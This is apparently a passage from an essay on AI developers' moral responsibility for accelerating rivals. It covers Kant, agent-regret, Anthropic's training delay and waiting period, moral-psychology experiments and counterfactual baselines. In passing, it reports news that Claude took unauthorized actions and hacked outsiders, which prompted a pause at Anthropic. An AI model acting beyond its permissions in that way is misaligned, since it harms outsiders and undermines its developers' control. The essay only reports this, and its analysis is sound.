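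Showing that joining was necessary doesn't help, either. Amodei comes close to claiming this when he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. If that gave Anthropic a duty to compete, it would get no credit when a rival copied its safety tests. It would also escape the blame, which might be worth losing the credit. Kant also wouldn't hold people responsible for the results of failing to do something meritorious. So if founding Anthropic was good but not a duty, its founders could have stayed out without being to blame for the more careless industry that followed.

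Hartman reports the philosopher Andrews Reath's explanation of the rule. People who do exactly what morality demands act on its authority and don't have to answer for the results, while people who do more or less than that act on their own authority and do. This explains why both merit and wrongdoing make people responsible for results, but it explains less well why merit makes them responsible only for the good ones. A man who builds his neighbours a footbridge he had no duty to build acts on his own authority whether they cross it safely or fall through it.

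Kant could answer that if the man built the bridge carelessly, he committed a separate wrong with its own bad results. Similarly, Anthropic's joining the race, publishing a safety method and buying computing power are different acts, and the company might earn credit for one and blame for another.

Even when Kant imputes a result to someone, he may not think they deserve more praise or blame for it. Some philosophers say that a reckless driver who kills a pedestrian is responsible for more than an equally reckless driver who meets nobody, but deserves no more blame. Hartman thinks Kant wrote too little to show whether he would agree, though the passage about debts suggests he wouldn't. If he would agree, an entrant could be responsible for its rivals' improvements and still deserve no more praise than an equally careful entrant that everybody ignored.

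### What would make joining meritorious

Amodei has to count rivals' haste to show that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer. A critic can therefore object that a defence based on that claim is circular, because a defender would count the haste when judging whether joining was right, then use that judgment as a reason to stop counting it.

Suppose a charity pays for a lifeguard at a dangerous beach, though it has no duty to. The lifeguard saves ten swimmers who would have come anyway. But families who used to go to the pool now come to the beach because it has a lifeguard, and four of them drown before he can reach them. The charity has done more good than harm, so it can plausibly call its work meritorious. But it would be misleading to boast of the ten rescues and leave out the four deaths on the grounds that the families chose to swim. If twelve had drowned, the charity could not have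 cited the ten rescues to call its work meritorious.

This doesn't mean the charity is to blame for the four deaths. But if it earns its credit by doing more good than harm, the credit should be for the difference. Similarly, an entrant that justifies itself by its overall effect on rivals can claim credit for that effect, but not for all of its good influence while ignoring the haste it caused.

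A defender can reply that merit doesn't have to depend on results. Kant holds that an act has more merit the greater the natural obstacles to it and the weaker the duty to do it. His example is someone who rescues a complete stranger from great distress at considerable sacrifice. The rescuer earns merit through the sacrifice, whatever the stranger does afterwards. So if Anthropic's founders joined the race out of concern for the world and made a real sacrifice to do so, they might have acted meritoriously before anyone knew how their rivals would respond.

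This avoids the circle, but then the sacrifice has to come from competing. Holding back Mythos cost Anthropic money, but that was a choice to compete a little less hard. Competing has paid extremely well. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic's share offering in November raised $81 billion, the most any company has ever raised that way. Karpf had remarked in September, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was very concerned about the dangers but not enough to delay the offering. Restricting Mythos has a decent claim to merit, and Anthropic can take credit for the good that came of it. But rivals hurry because Anthropic competes, and the merit of holding back one model doesn't extend to competing.

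The founders' motives may be a better basis for merit, since even Zarkesh thinks the company's founding premise was sincere. But Kant doesn't let a good motive make up for a wrong act. In an example that Hartman quotes, someone lies to a murderer, saying that the intended victim isn't at home. The victim has in fact slipped out, and the murderer meets him in the street and kills him. Kant holds the liar responsible for the death, "however well disposed he may be". It seems right that good motives can't earn credit for an act that wrongs somebody, although many people find Kant absurdly strict about lying.

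So a defender first has to show that joining didn't wrong the people it put at risk. If that depends on whether the benefits outweigh the added risk, the defender has to do the weighing that the appeal to motive was meant to avoid. A critic who says joining was wrong because it hurried rivals has a similar problem, since the developer's good influence on rivals might have outweighed the harm from hurrying them. The critic can avoid this by arguing that harm counts for more than benefit.

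### Blame without matching credit

Most people think the duty not to harm others is stricter than the duty to help them. An ambulance driver may not run over one person to reach two others in time. If AI developers have the same duty, an entrant's good effects on its rivals have to exceed its bad effects by a comfortable margin.

In the earlier example, the imaginary company's effects on its rivals remove 3 percentage points of risk and add 2. If added and removed risk count equally, the company does more good than harm. If each point added counts *w* times as much as a point removed, it does more good than harm only if 3 is greater than 2*w*. Anyone who sets *w* above 1.5 would therefore tell the company to stay out of the race, even though its joining makes the world safer.

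Anthropic could reply that this extra strictness applies mainly to harm people cause directly. The ambulance driver kills the pedestrian, whereas Anthropic makes it more likely that OpenAI will release something dangerous. This seems partly right, because the duty not to make other people's harmful conduct more likely is presumably less strict than the duty not to kill. So *w* should be lower than it is for the driver, but it isn't obvious that *w* should be as low as one, particularly for a company that knows it is having this effect.

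The critic can also ask who benefits and who bears the risk. A factory that poisons one river can't compensate the people downstream by cleaning a different river. If it poisons and cleans the same river, and the water ends up cleaner, they have much less to complain about, although they might ask why it couldn't clean the river without poisoning it.

The worst AI disasters are like the single river, because they would threaten everybody. A rival's haste endangers the same people its safety tests protect, so if the total risk falls, nearly everyone is safer. Smaller harms are more like two rivers. If a rival rushes out a model that criminals use to shut down a hospital, a better filter that protected someone else does not help the patients.

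No one asked the people at risk for their consent in either case. A defender might say that people would agree to anything that made them safer overall. That is plausible to someone who shares Amodei's view of the danger, but not to the critic Olle Häggström. Häggström writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that Amodei's plan will probably end with AI wiping out humanity.

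AI companies put the public at risk without asking for consent, as drivers do with pedestrians. But drivers have to obey speed limits set by a legislature that pedestrians can vote out. Amodei's proposed law would give the public a similar say by letting the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Without such a law, each company largely decides for everyone else how much danger is acceptable. This is a fair complaint against Anthropic, but it applies equally to its rivals.

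The critic's last argument is that a rival deserves no praise for testing its models properly, because that is only its basic duty. But testing OpenAI's models was OpenAI's duty, and Anthropic had no duty to make that happen. Similarly, a friend who reminds a forgetful borrower to repay a loan does a little more than she has to, even though the borrower who then repays it does only what he owes.

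The argument works better when an entrant leads only by example. Kant would credit Anthropic when others follow its example only if the example went beyond its duty, so he would give it no credit when others copy a test that any developer ought to run. Critics who set high standards for every developer therefore have less reason to credit Anthropic when others copy it.

### What a justified entrant still owes

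Suppose Anthropic was right to join, all things considered. It might still owe something for the harm that its hurried rivals do.

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse about it than any bystander, and people would think badly of him if he cheerfully remarked that he had been driving carefully. Williams called the driver's feeling *agent-regret*, meaning regret about something a person has brought about. It often comes with a wish to make amends, and it doesn't require the person to have done wrong.

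Anthropic's leaders could likewise regret their rivals' haste as something they helped to cause, not just as a sad fact about the industry. But the lorry driver didn't know he would hit anyone, while Amodei expects his rivals to rush. Amodei is more like an official who orders a hospital evacuated before a flood, knowing the journey may kill some of the frailest patients. The order may be right, but we would expect the official to have more to say to the patients' families than the driver has to say to his victim's family.

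David Enoch (2012), in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, agrees with Williams that agent-regret is often appropriate, but disagrees about what follows from it. He distinguishes *being* responsible from *taking* responsibility, and argues that people can make themselves responsible, by an act of will, for things on the edge of their agency. Sometimes they have a moral duty to do so. Such things include what their child or country does, and results of their own acts that they neither intended nor foresaw.

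Goetze (2021) illustrates this in *Moral Entanglement* with a father whose teenage daughter commits an armed robbery and injures several people. He didn't put her up to it or drive her to it by bad parenting. If he said only this, he would be telling the truth, but most people would think he should say more. On Enoch's view, he should take on obligations such as apologising, explaining how she went so wrong, or helping the injured. Goetze thinks that in some cases like this the father already has these obligations and only has to fulfil them.

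OpenAI's haste is partly a result of what Anthropic does. OpenAI isn't Anthropic's child, and Anthropic can't tell it what to do, but Anthropic foresaw the haste, which in one respect makes the connection closer than in some of Enoch's examples. If Enoch is right, Anthropic is answerable for that haste only if it chooses to be, though it would be wrong to refuse. If Goetze's alternative fits better, Anthropic already has something to answer for, whether or not it says so.

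Susan Wolf describes a nameless virtue, a readiness to take responsibility for more than is clearly one's own. Mason (2023), in *Pitfalls of being in the world*, notes that Wolf discusses only things people do inadvertently, while Enoch's account is much broader. Wolf's virtue therefore doesn't automatically extend to a strategy that a company adopts knowing the risks. Still, it would be strange if a decent person had to take responsibility for accidents but not for a harm they had predicted.

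Someone can take responsibility by accepting blame, which means admitting fault. They can also answer for an effect by acknowledging that they helped cause it, explaining why they acted as they did, and taking questions. Or they can repair it by undoing some of the damage or helping the people it hurt. A surgeon whose patient can't walk after a risky but justified operation has no reason to accept blame, but she should still explain what happened and make sure the patient gets physiotherapy.

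A developer that was right to join the race is in much the same position. It needn't accept blame for its rivals' haste, but it should answer for its part in that haste and repair what it reasonably can. Anthropic has begun to answer for its part by listing the acceleration among the downsides in its own risk assessment. When Amodei told Calvin that he took responsibility, however, he was accepting blame for particular mistakes in what Anthropic had said and proposed.

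Amodei takes a narrower view of legal liability. He writes, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, that AI companies should be responsible for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault". By that standard, a company that joined rightly and took care would owe nothing for a rival's accident. That may be sensible for courts, which would struggle to work out how far Anthropic had hurried anyone. But the surgeon owes her patient something even though she isn't at fault.

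### The delay and the waiting period

In his November essay, Amodei announced two steps that Anthropic was taking alone. It had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

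Amodei explained that Anthropic delayed the training because it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees away from teams that push the frontier. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary.

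Amodei didn't offer either step as an apology or as amends for hurrying anyone. He wrote that the delay was meant to hold Anthropic to a higher standard and that no incident had prompted it. An earlier pause looked more like repair, because it responded to something that had gone wrong at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old work.

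People can repair a harm without calling it repair, though, and slowing down is the obvious way to make up for speeding others up. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would come about four weeks later. They estimate that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although they think this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

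Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their figure doesn't independently support Lifland's, because they calculated it with the AI Futures Project's model.

Delays of days or weeks are worth having, but they are probably small compared with how much Anthropic has added to the pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News. If Anthropic kept up that rate for a year but stopped completely for six weeks, it would still make as much progress as in about 92 weeks at the old rate. The estimate covers only Anthropic's own speed, and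 the company's effect on other developers might be larger or smaller.

The steps might also help in ways not included in these estimates. Better security makes it harder for anyone to catch up by stealing a Claude model. A rival that sees Anthropic slow down may feel less pressure to skip a test, or it may use the six weeks to get closer.

Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which doesn't suggest that investors expected the delay to be very costly, though share prices move for many reasons. The size of the sacrifice matters a good deal if Anthropic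 wants credit for making it, but much less if the aim is repair, which can succeed without a large sacrifice.

Häggström thinks the steps fall absurdly short. He calculates that even if six more generations of Claude separate us from the point of no return, waiting 14 days for each would delay it by only 84 days. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days at first, but Häggström objects that Amodei won't do this alone. Häggström argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever the others do. If he is right, the longer wait is a duty, and on Kant's rule Anthropic would get no credit when rivals copied it. But a company that was right to join the race isn't in the position he describes, and it can reasonably consider whether waiting alone would do any good.

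Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a frontier company stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capability research too, and move the staff to alignment and products. If others didn't pause in response, the company would start training again. This comes closer to undoing the acceleration because it gives rivals a chance to slow down without falling further behind. It also partly answers Amodei's worry that a company that slows down alone will lose its influence, since the company wouldn't have to stay behind for long. The company would still have to judge whether the others had really stopped, and the evidence may be unclear.

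A developer that was justified in joining the race may not owe its rivals' potential victims a pause of that kind. But it at least owes them its best estimate of how much it has sped up those rivals, because without that estimate the potential victims can't tell how much of the damage six weeks and 14 days would undo.

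## How people assign praise and blame when someone else acts in between

Philosophers and courts disagree about how much a rival's choice changes what an entrant deserves. Psychologists have asked ordinary people simpler versions of the question, usually by giving them a short story and asking how much praise or blame someone in it should get. The results suggest two opposite predictions. One is that people will blame an entrant for hurrying its rivals but give it little credit for making them safer. The other is that people will blame a reckless rival and think the entrant had little to do with the harm.

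### The chairman who didn't care

In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In both, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits. The programme will also harm the environment in one version and help it in the other. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms or helps the environment as predicted.

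The chairman has the same attitude in both stories, but readers judged him differently. When the environment suffered, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it benefited, 77% said he had not helped it intentionally. Knobe tried a military version on 42 people, in which a lieutenant sends soldiers up a hill without caring whether this puts them in the line of fire or takes them out of it. The answers split in much the same way. Across the two experiments, readers' ratings averaged 4.8 out of 6 for blame and 1.4 for praise.

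FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, lists two successful replications of the study. One of them, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), found a gap of 1.75 standard deviations between the two stories, compared with 1.45 in the original. But *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب*, a study of 416 Iranian university students, found no such asymmetry in any of its 16 scenarios. Only 26 students read each scenario, though that should have been enough to reveal a gap as large as Knobe's. The pattern may depend partly on culture, or on how researchers write the stories.

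An AI developer would be in a similar position to the chairman if it entered the race purely for profit, knowing that its rivals would respond by hurrying and also by tightening some safeguards. Knobe's result suggests that people would blame it for the hurry and give it very little credit for the safeguards. Anthropic could likewise get little credit whenever it improves a rival's conduct by accident. For example, few people would thank Anthropic if OpenAI tightened its controls after reading about Claude hacking outsiders.

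Anthropic is trying to bring about most of the upward pull, whereas the chairman wasn't trying to help the environment, so his low score for praise tells us little about someone who sets out to help. But trying to help may not be enough to earn praise. *Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required* (2024) ties praise to doing more than people expect or demand. In its example, saving a life looks more like going beyond duty when an engineer does it than when a physician does. A company that has publicly presented itself as careful may therefore get less praise for being careful than a company with no such reputation.

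### Reluctant harm and reluctant help

Amodei also says he wants the whole industry to slow down, whereas the chairman didn't mind the harm. *Asymmetry in Judgments of Moral Blame and Praise* (Pizarro, Uhlmann and Salovey, 2003) provides some evidence on whether reluctance reduces blame. In the study, 189 Yale students read about people who acted either deliberately or on an overwhelming impulse. In one story a man pays an elderly woman's $50 grocery bill, and in another a man walks out on a $50 restaurant bill. Acting on impulse reduced the blame for bad acts but did not significantly change the praise for good ones.

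Pizarro and colleagues suspected that readers were guessing how each person felt about his own impulse. People assume that a man who smashes a car window in a rage would rather not have such rages, while a man who gives away his only jacket out of sympathy is glad to be sympathetic. To test this, they told 47 students in a second experiment that some of the impulsive characters wished they didn't have the impulse. This lowered the praise for good acts and lowered the blame for bad acts further. In a third experiment, 37 students rated how much each character wanted his impulse, and their ratings largely accounted for the difference between praise and blame.

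Amodei's position is a little like that of the man who wishes he weren't angry. He competes hard but says he would prefer everyone to compete less hard. If readers believe him, they may blame him less for the results. But the students were excusing people who had lost control, whereas signing $500 billion of computing deals is a deliberate strategy. I expect that to reduce blame much less, if at all.

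The finding may apply better to the rivals. If people think of competitive pressure as something like an irresistible impulse, they might partly excuse OpenAI for hurrying under pressure from Anthropic while still giving it full praise for the safeguards it adopted under the same pressure. That would favor OpenAI and leave Anthropic with more of the blame for the haste.

### Adding a second person

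In Knobe's story, the chairman makes the decision and the programme produces the outcome. In *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues added a vice-president who plans and carries out the programme. Blame for bad outcomes without thanks for good ones fell mainly to the person who made the decision, though one might expect it to fall to the person who merely carried out the plan.

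In the larger of two versions, 164 readers rated each man from 0 to 100 on how much blame or praise he deserved and how much he intended the effect, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The chairman scored 73 when the environment suffered and 29 when it benefited. The vice-president scored 64 for the harm and 54 for the benefit. In an earlier version with 56 people, his scores were 77 and 75. Gantman and colleagues conclude that people see someone who carries out a decision as less of a moral agent than someone who makes it.

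In the AI race, Anthropic decides to compete and OpenAI decides when to launch, so neither is carrying out someone else's decision. People might therefore treat both companies as lopsidedly as they treated the chairman, each for the side effects of its own decisions. The closest parallel to the vice-president is a rival that adopts a safety method Anthropic designed and published. If the comparison holds, people would give that rival solid credit for doing the work, even though Anthropic had the idea.

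The same researchers asked 144 people about an oil spill involving three companies, closely modelled on the Deepwater Horizon disaster. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave an average of 79 points of blame to the company that made the decisions, 61 to the one that installed the faulty rig and 46 to the one that owned it. These add up to 186, so people weren't dividing a fixed amount of blame, the mistake Kaiserman calls the pie fallacy. When the researchers made them divide 100 points among the companies instead, the company that made the decisions got 44.

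People may spread praise more widely than blame. Gantman and colleagues describe an experiment by Schein, Jackson and Gray about a risky investment involving several people. Readers placed most of the responsibility on the chief executive who had made the decision when the investment failed, but when it succeeded they also praised the people who had given advice and carried it out. By analogy, people would blame OpenAI for an accident at OpenAI, but Anthropic, as a sort of adviser, could share the praise if the industry became safer.

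*Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011) reports the experiments most relevant to the demand for a single standard. In these games, one player could keep money from a poorer player, and a third party could punish the selfish one. The third party punished less when the money passed through an intermediary, even a completely passive one, although the poorest player ended up with less. In a separate study, putting an intermediary between a donor and a charity reduced the reward for giving. People therefore seem to discount both good and bad effects when there is an intermediary, so an entrant would get less credit and less blame for how its rivals respond.

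### When the second person breaks a rule

In the cases so far, the second person has done nothing especially wrong. In the 1870 American case *Carter v. Towne*, a shopkeeper sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt put it where they knew the child could get it, and the child found it and was injured. The court held that the shopkeeper hadn't caused the injury, because of what the mother and aunt had done. In *Causal Superseding*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues tested whether ordinary people reason like the court.

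In one study, 120 people read about two colleagues, Billy and Suzy, who log in to a central computer at nine in the morning. Nobody at the company knows that two people logging in at once will delete some emails. When company rules allowed both to log in, readers' average agreement that Suzy caused the deletion was 4.12 on a scale from 1 to 7. When the rules barred Billy from logging in at that hour, it was 2.13, although Suzy had done the same thing.

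Kominsky and colleagues explain this by proposing that when someone breaks a rule, readers naturally imagine them keeping it. If Billy had stayed off the computer, Suzy's login would have deleted nothing, so she seems less of a cause. This explanation predicts that Billy's misconduct won't affect how people judge Suzy if she could have produced the result alone, and another experiment, with 240 people, confirmed this. Billy's forbidden arrival lowered Suzy's rating from 4.11 to 2.46 when it took two people to set off a motion detector, but hardly changed it when one was enough.

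If OpenAI skipped a safety test to keep up with Anthropic and an accident followed, people would easily imagine OpenAI running the test and nobody getting hurt, even with Anthropic competing just as hard. Anthropic would then seem to have had less to do with the accident, which would support its defenders.

But Suzy didn't give Billy a reason to log in. The two happened to act at the same time, whereas Anthropic's lead is part of the reason OpenAI hurries. And readers rated how much Suzy caused the result, not how much blame she deserved.

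### When one person sets another going

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, studied cases in which one person's act leads to another's. They ran seven experiments with 480 people each. In one story, a tourist drops a nut from the top of a skyscraper. The nut lands in a cup of coffee, and a businessman jumps up to avoid being scalded. He knocks over a table, which sends another man backwards onto his head and kills him. The researchers varied what the tourist and the businessman foresaw and wanted, and combined ratings of blame, moral responsibility, causation and free will into a score from 1 to 7.

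The tourist's attitude made a large difference to how responsible people held him. His responsibility score was about 3.5 when he dropped the nut without foreseeing that anyone would jump, and about 4.0 when he foresaw the jump but didn't want it. In the next experiment, wanting the businessman to jump raised the score from about 4.2 to 5.2, even though the tourist had no idea that anyone would die. Anthropic is closest to the tourist who foresees the jump but doesn't want it, since Amodei expects his rivals to hurry. These figures suggest that foresight adds to an entrant's responsibility, but only about half as much as wanting the response would.

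The businessman's attitude mattered less to the tourist's responsibility score. When the tourist merely foresaw the jump, he scored 4.45 if the businessman also merely foresaw the death and 3.86 if the businessman jumped up in order to kill Cedric, a reduction of about 0.6 points. OpenAI's managers don't want an accident, however rushed they are, so Anthropic might not get even that reduction. Billy made Suzy seem much less of a cause without trying to delete anything, but he was breaking a rule. Murray and Lombrozo didn't test a businessman who was merely careless.

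Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, found even less evidence that the second person's guilt reduces blame for the first. In their study, 136 people in Britain read about Adam, who instructs Ben to attack a woman, and she dies. When Adam wanted her dead, readers blamed the two men about equally. When he wanted Ben only to "rough up" the victim, they blamed Adam slightly less, giving him 85 out of 100 for blame and Ben 94. Whether Ben meant to kill her made no significant difference to the gap between the two men's scores. The high scores don't carry over to Anthropic, because Adam had ordered a crime.

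The first person's intentions can also change what people think of the second. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw told 78 people about a government that destroys its country's food stores, after which hungry workers raid a village and kill people. Readers blamed the workers less if the government had caused the shortage to provoke the raid (4.35) than if it had done so by accident (5.32), though the workers knew nothing about the plan. They blamed the government more if it had planned the raid (6.27 against 5.05). A later experiment suggested that the workers got less blame because readers believed the government had made them do it, not because blaming the government left less blame for the workers.

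Because Anthropic wants its rivals to be careful, it would not have planned for OpenAI to act hastily, so this effect would not reduce OpenAI's blame for haste. Murray and Lombrozo likewise found that the tourist's foresight alone did not reduce the businessman's responsibility. Anthropic does, however, plan for rivals to adopt safety practices. If the pattern extends to good acts, people would see Anthropic as having made OpenAI adopt a practice and would give OpenAI less credit for it. This is a guess, because Phillips and Shaw tested only harmful acts.

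### Which prediction fits an AI developer

Anthropic intends the upward pull on its rivals, so Knobe's low score for praise doesn't apply to most of it. The low score does apply among people who doubt that intention. Someone who thinks Anthropic cares only about winning, as some signatories of the MisAnthropic statement may, will see the company as Knobe's chairman and any improvement in its rivals as a lucky side effect. *Valence of agents and recipients moderates the side effect effect* (2022) found that readers judged side effects differently depending on whether the agent was a good or a bad character. Two people who agree about everything Anthropic caused could therefore still disagree about how much credit or blame it deserves, because they started with different opinions of the company.

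How much people blame the entrant for a rival's acceleration depends a lot on whether the rival broke a rule. Skipping a promised safety test resembles Billy's forbidden login, but buying more chips doesn't, particularly if Amodei is right that this is ordinary business. So a defender can expect a reckless rival to draw attention away from the entrant, but not a rival that gets faster by ordinary means. Kominsky and colleagues also found that a very unlikely roll of the dice made a coin toss seem less of a cause of winning a game, so an unusual event can have the same effect as a broken rule. If every developer is rushing, haste isn't unusual. It would be unusual for a careless company to suddenly become careful, and people might then give that company the credit Anthropic was hoping for.

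It also matters whether the accident could have happened without the rival. If Anthropic's own model could have caused the same accident, Anthropic is like Suzy in the case where one person is enough to set off the alarm, and the rival's recklessness shouldn't make Anthropic seem any less of a cause.

My best guess is that people would praise Anthropic a fair amount for practices it visibly set out to spread, blame it moderately for a rival's ordinary haste, and blame it less when the rival had plainly broken the rules. None of these experiments involved AI companies, and the three oil companies are the closest comparison. Each story also has only one outcome, good or bad, while a company entering the field produces both at once. A better test would describe a developer whose competitor adopts one safeguard and skips another in response, vary which response the developer wanted, and ask for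 praise and blame of both companies on separate scales.

### What people think and what anyone deserves

Even a perfect experiment of that kind would measure only what people think Anthropic deserves, and people can be wrong. Knobe warns that ordinary language does not settle what counts as intentional, and Gantman and colleagues warn against treating their ratings as a guide to how we should assign blame. Coffman's passive intermediaries illustrate the problem, since it is hard to think of a good reason to punish someone less because the money passed through a person who could do nothing about it. If part of our inclination to excuse an entrant comes from the same habit, we should trust that inclination less.

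Other patterns are easier to defend. The chairman who ignores a harm is at fault for failing to give weight to something he ought to care about, while the chairman who ignores a benefit has done nothing to earn praise. So it may be reasonable to blame the first and not praise the second, and the difference needn't come from a bias against companies or profit. On that reading, an entrant earns credit by trying to make its rivals safer and avoids some blame by taking seriously the risk that they will rush, regardless of who made the final decision.

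The experiments are most relevant to arguments that already rely on common sense, as Hart and Honoré's does. For the voluntary intervention principle to remove an entrant's blame but leave its credit, people would have to discount the first person's role only when the result is bad. Kominsky and colleagues tested a version in which the deleted emails contained dangerous viruses, so everyone was better off without them. Billy's rule-breaking still lowered Suzy's rating, from 4.27 to 2.90.

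## Measuring both effects against the same alternative

Someone can judge good and bad results by the same rule and still misjudge an entrant by getting the size of the two effects wrong. The size of an effect depends on the baseline, which is the alternative we compare with what actually happened. A shop can advertise a £100 coat as half off after charging £200 for one week, even if the coat cost £110 for the rest of the year.

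An entrant can do something similar with its rivals, measuring its credit against a world in which they adopt no safeguards and its blame against a world in which they race anyway. A critic can do the reverse, saying that without the entrant, rivals would still have become more careful and the whole industry might have slowed down.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of an AI catastrophe would be 10% if the entrant had never existed. The entrant lowers that risk by 2 percentage points by pulling rivals toward safer practices, and raises it by 1.5 points by speeding them up. Ignoring any risk from the entrant's own models, the actual risk is 9.5%, half a percentage point lower than it would be without the entrant.

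A defender might instead compare today's risk with the 12% risk in a world where rivals have no safeguards. The defender denies that the entrant hurried anyone, and so puts the risk with today's safeguards at 8% and credits the entrant with a 4-point reduction. But rivals would have adopted safeguards worth 2 of those points without the entrant, and another 1.5 points come from leaving out the acceleration.

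A critic might say that rivals would have adopted the better safeguards anyway, so the entrant deserves no credit for them. If that were true, the risk without the entrant would have been 8%, and the entrant would have added 1.5 points. The critic then compares the actual 9.5% with the 4.5% risk under a coordinated slowdown, and blames the entrant for 5 points.

| Who is measuring | Starting point | End point | Result |
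|---|---|---|---|
| Someone using one baseline | 10%, no entrant | 9.5% | 0.5 points safer |
| The defender | 12%, no safeguards at rivals | 8% | 4 points safer |
| The critic | 4.5%, coordinated slowdown | 9.5% | 5 points more dangerous |

The defender and the critic may agree about everything each company did, and they end up nine points apart only because they disagree about what would have happened otherwise.

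### Choosing the alternative

Amodei and Zarkesh both compare the actual world with one in which Anthropic doesn't exist, so the pull and the acceleration should both be measured against that alternative. In that world, Anthropic's researchers would be working somewhere else, as Carlsmith pointed out, and some of its investors' money would presumably have gone to OpenAI.

The result also depends on when Anthropic disappears in the alternative. A world in which nobody founded it differs greatly from one in which it closes tomorrow, after its rivals have spent years learning from it and competing with it. The first comparison is relevant to whether the founders did well to join the race, and the second to whether the company should stay. Someone who credits Anthropic with everything its rivals have learned since its founding, but counts only the haste that would stop if it closed tomorrow,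 is again measuring the two effects against different alternatives.

Critics have some reason to bring up a possible slowdown. Karpf writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology the market rewards. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the industry would have slowed down if Anthropic had stayed out. To count the slowdown fairly, we have to weight it by how much Anthropic's entry changed the chance of it happening.

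In the invented example, a slowdown would reduce the risk without the entrant from 10% to 4.5%. If staying out would have made a slowdown 10 percentage points more likely, the average risk without the entrant would have been 9.45%, and the entrant's net benefit would be gone. The critic therefore only has to show that the entrant lowered the chance of a slowdown by about 9 percentage points, even if a slowdown was never likely. But a defender can use the same arithmetic: if the entrant's support makes a slowdown 10 percentage points more likely, that reduces the risk by another half a percentage point.

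Amodei himself writes in his September essay that slowing down to delay critical levels of capability by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment. But he thinks pausing made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. If he is right, the slowdown is a better baseline for what Anthropic does now than for its decision to join. Someone who thinks governments could have prepared during an earlier slowdown would use it as the baseline for both.

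A company can also make the world safer than it would be without that company and still do much less good than it could have. A critic can reasonably ask whether Anthropic has done as much good as it could have, but that is a different question from whether the world is better off with Anthropic in it.

Anthropic has its own rules for a related comparison. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines a "marginal risk analysis" as an argument that Anthropic's models pose relatively less risk once we consider the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic uses such an argument to justify going ahead when the industry's risk is high, it has to report on four things:

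- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors';
- how that comparison affected its risk assessment;
- what benefits, if any, come from continuing;
- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's chief executive, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must all agree.

These are useful safeguards against a company excusing itself too easily. But Anthropic could have avoided any risk at OpenAI that exists because Anthropic hurried it, so Anthropic can't treat that as background risk. None of the four items explicitly requires an estimate of this risk, although Anthropic did discuss the acceleration in its August assessment.

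### Rivals that race anyway but follow an example

Anthropic's case for being at the frontier starts from a prediction that others will build powerful AI whatever it does. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave, calls the strategy a calculated bet and says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. When the company dropped its promise to pause alone, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave a similar reason, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads a January essay by Amodei as saying outright that others will go ahead regardless.

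The race to the top depends on a different prediction, that Anthropic's conduct changes what others do. Dubach calls the two predictions the halves of Anthropic's founding thesis. They look inconsistent, because rivals too determined for Anthropic to slow down seem unlikely to copy its safety tests.

One answer is that rivals respond to Anthropic on safeguards but not on pace. This could well be true of some of them. A competitor can adopt a published method for blocking questions about biological weapons at fairly little cost, and doing so might save it from a scandal, but it could lose a large part of its business by waiting six months. And if a company is already using every chip it can buy, more pressure may not make it much faster.

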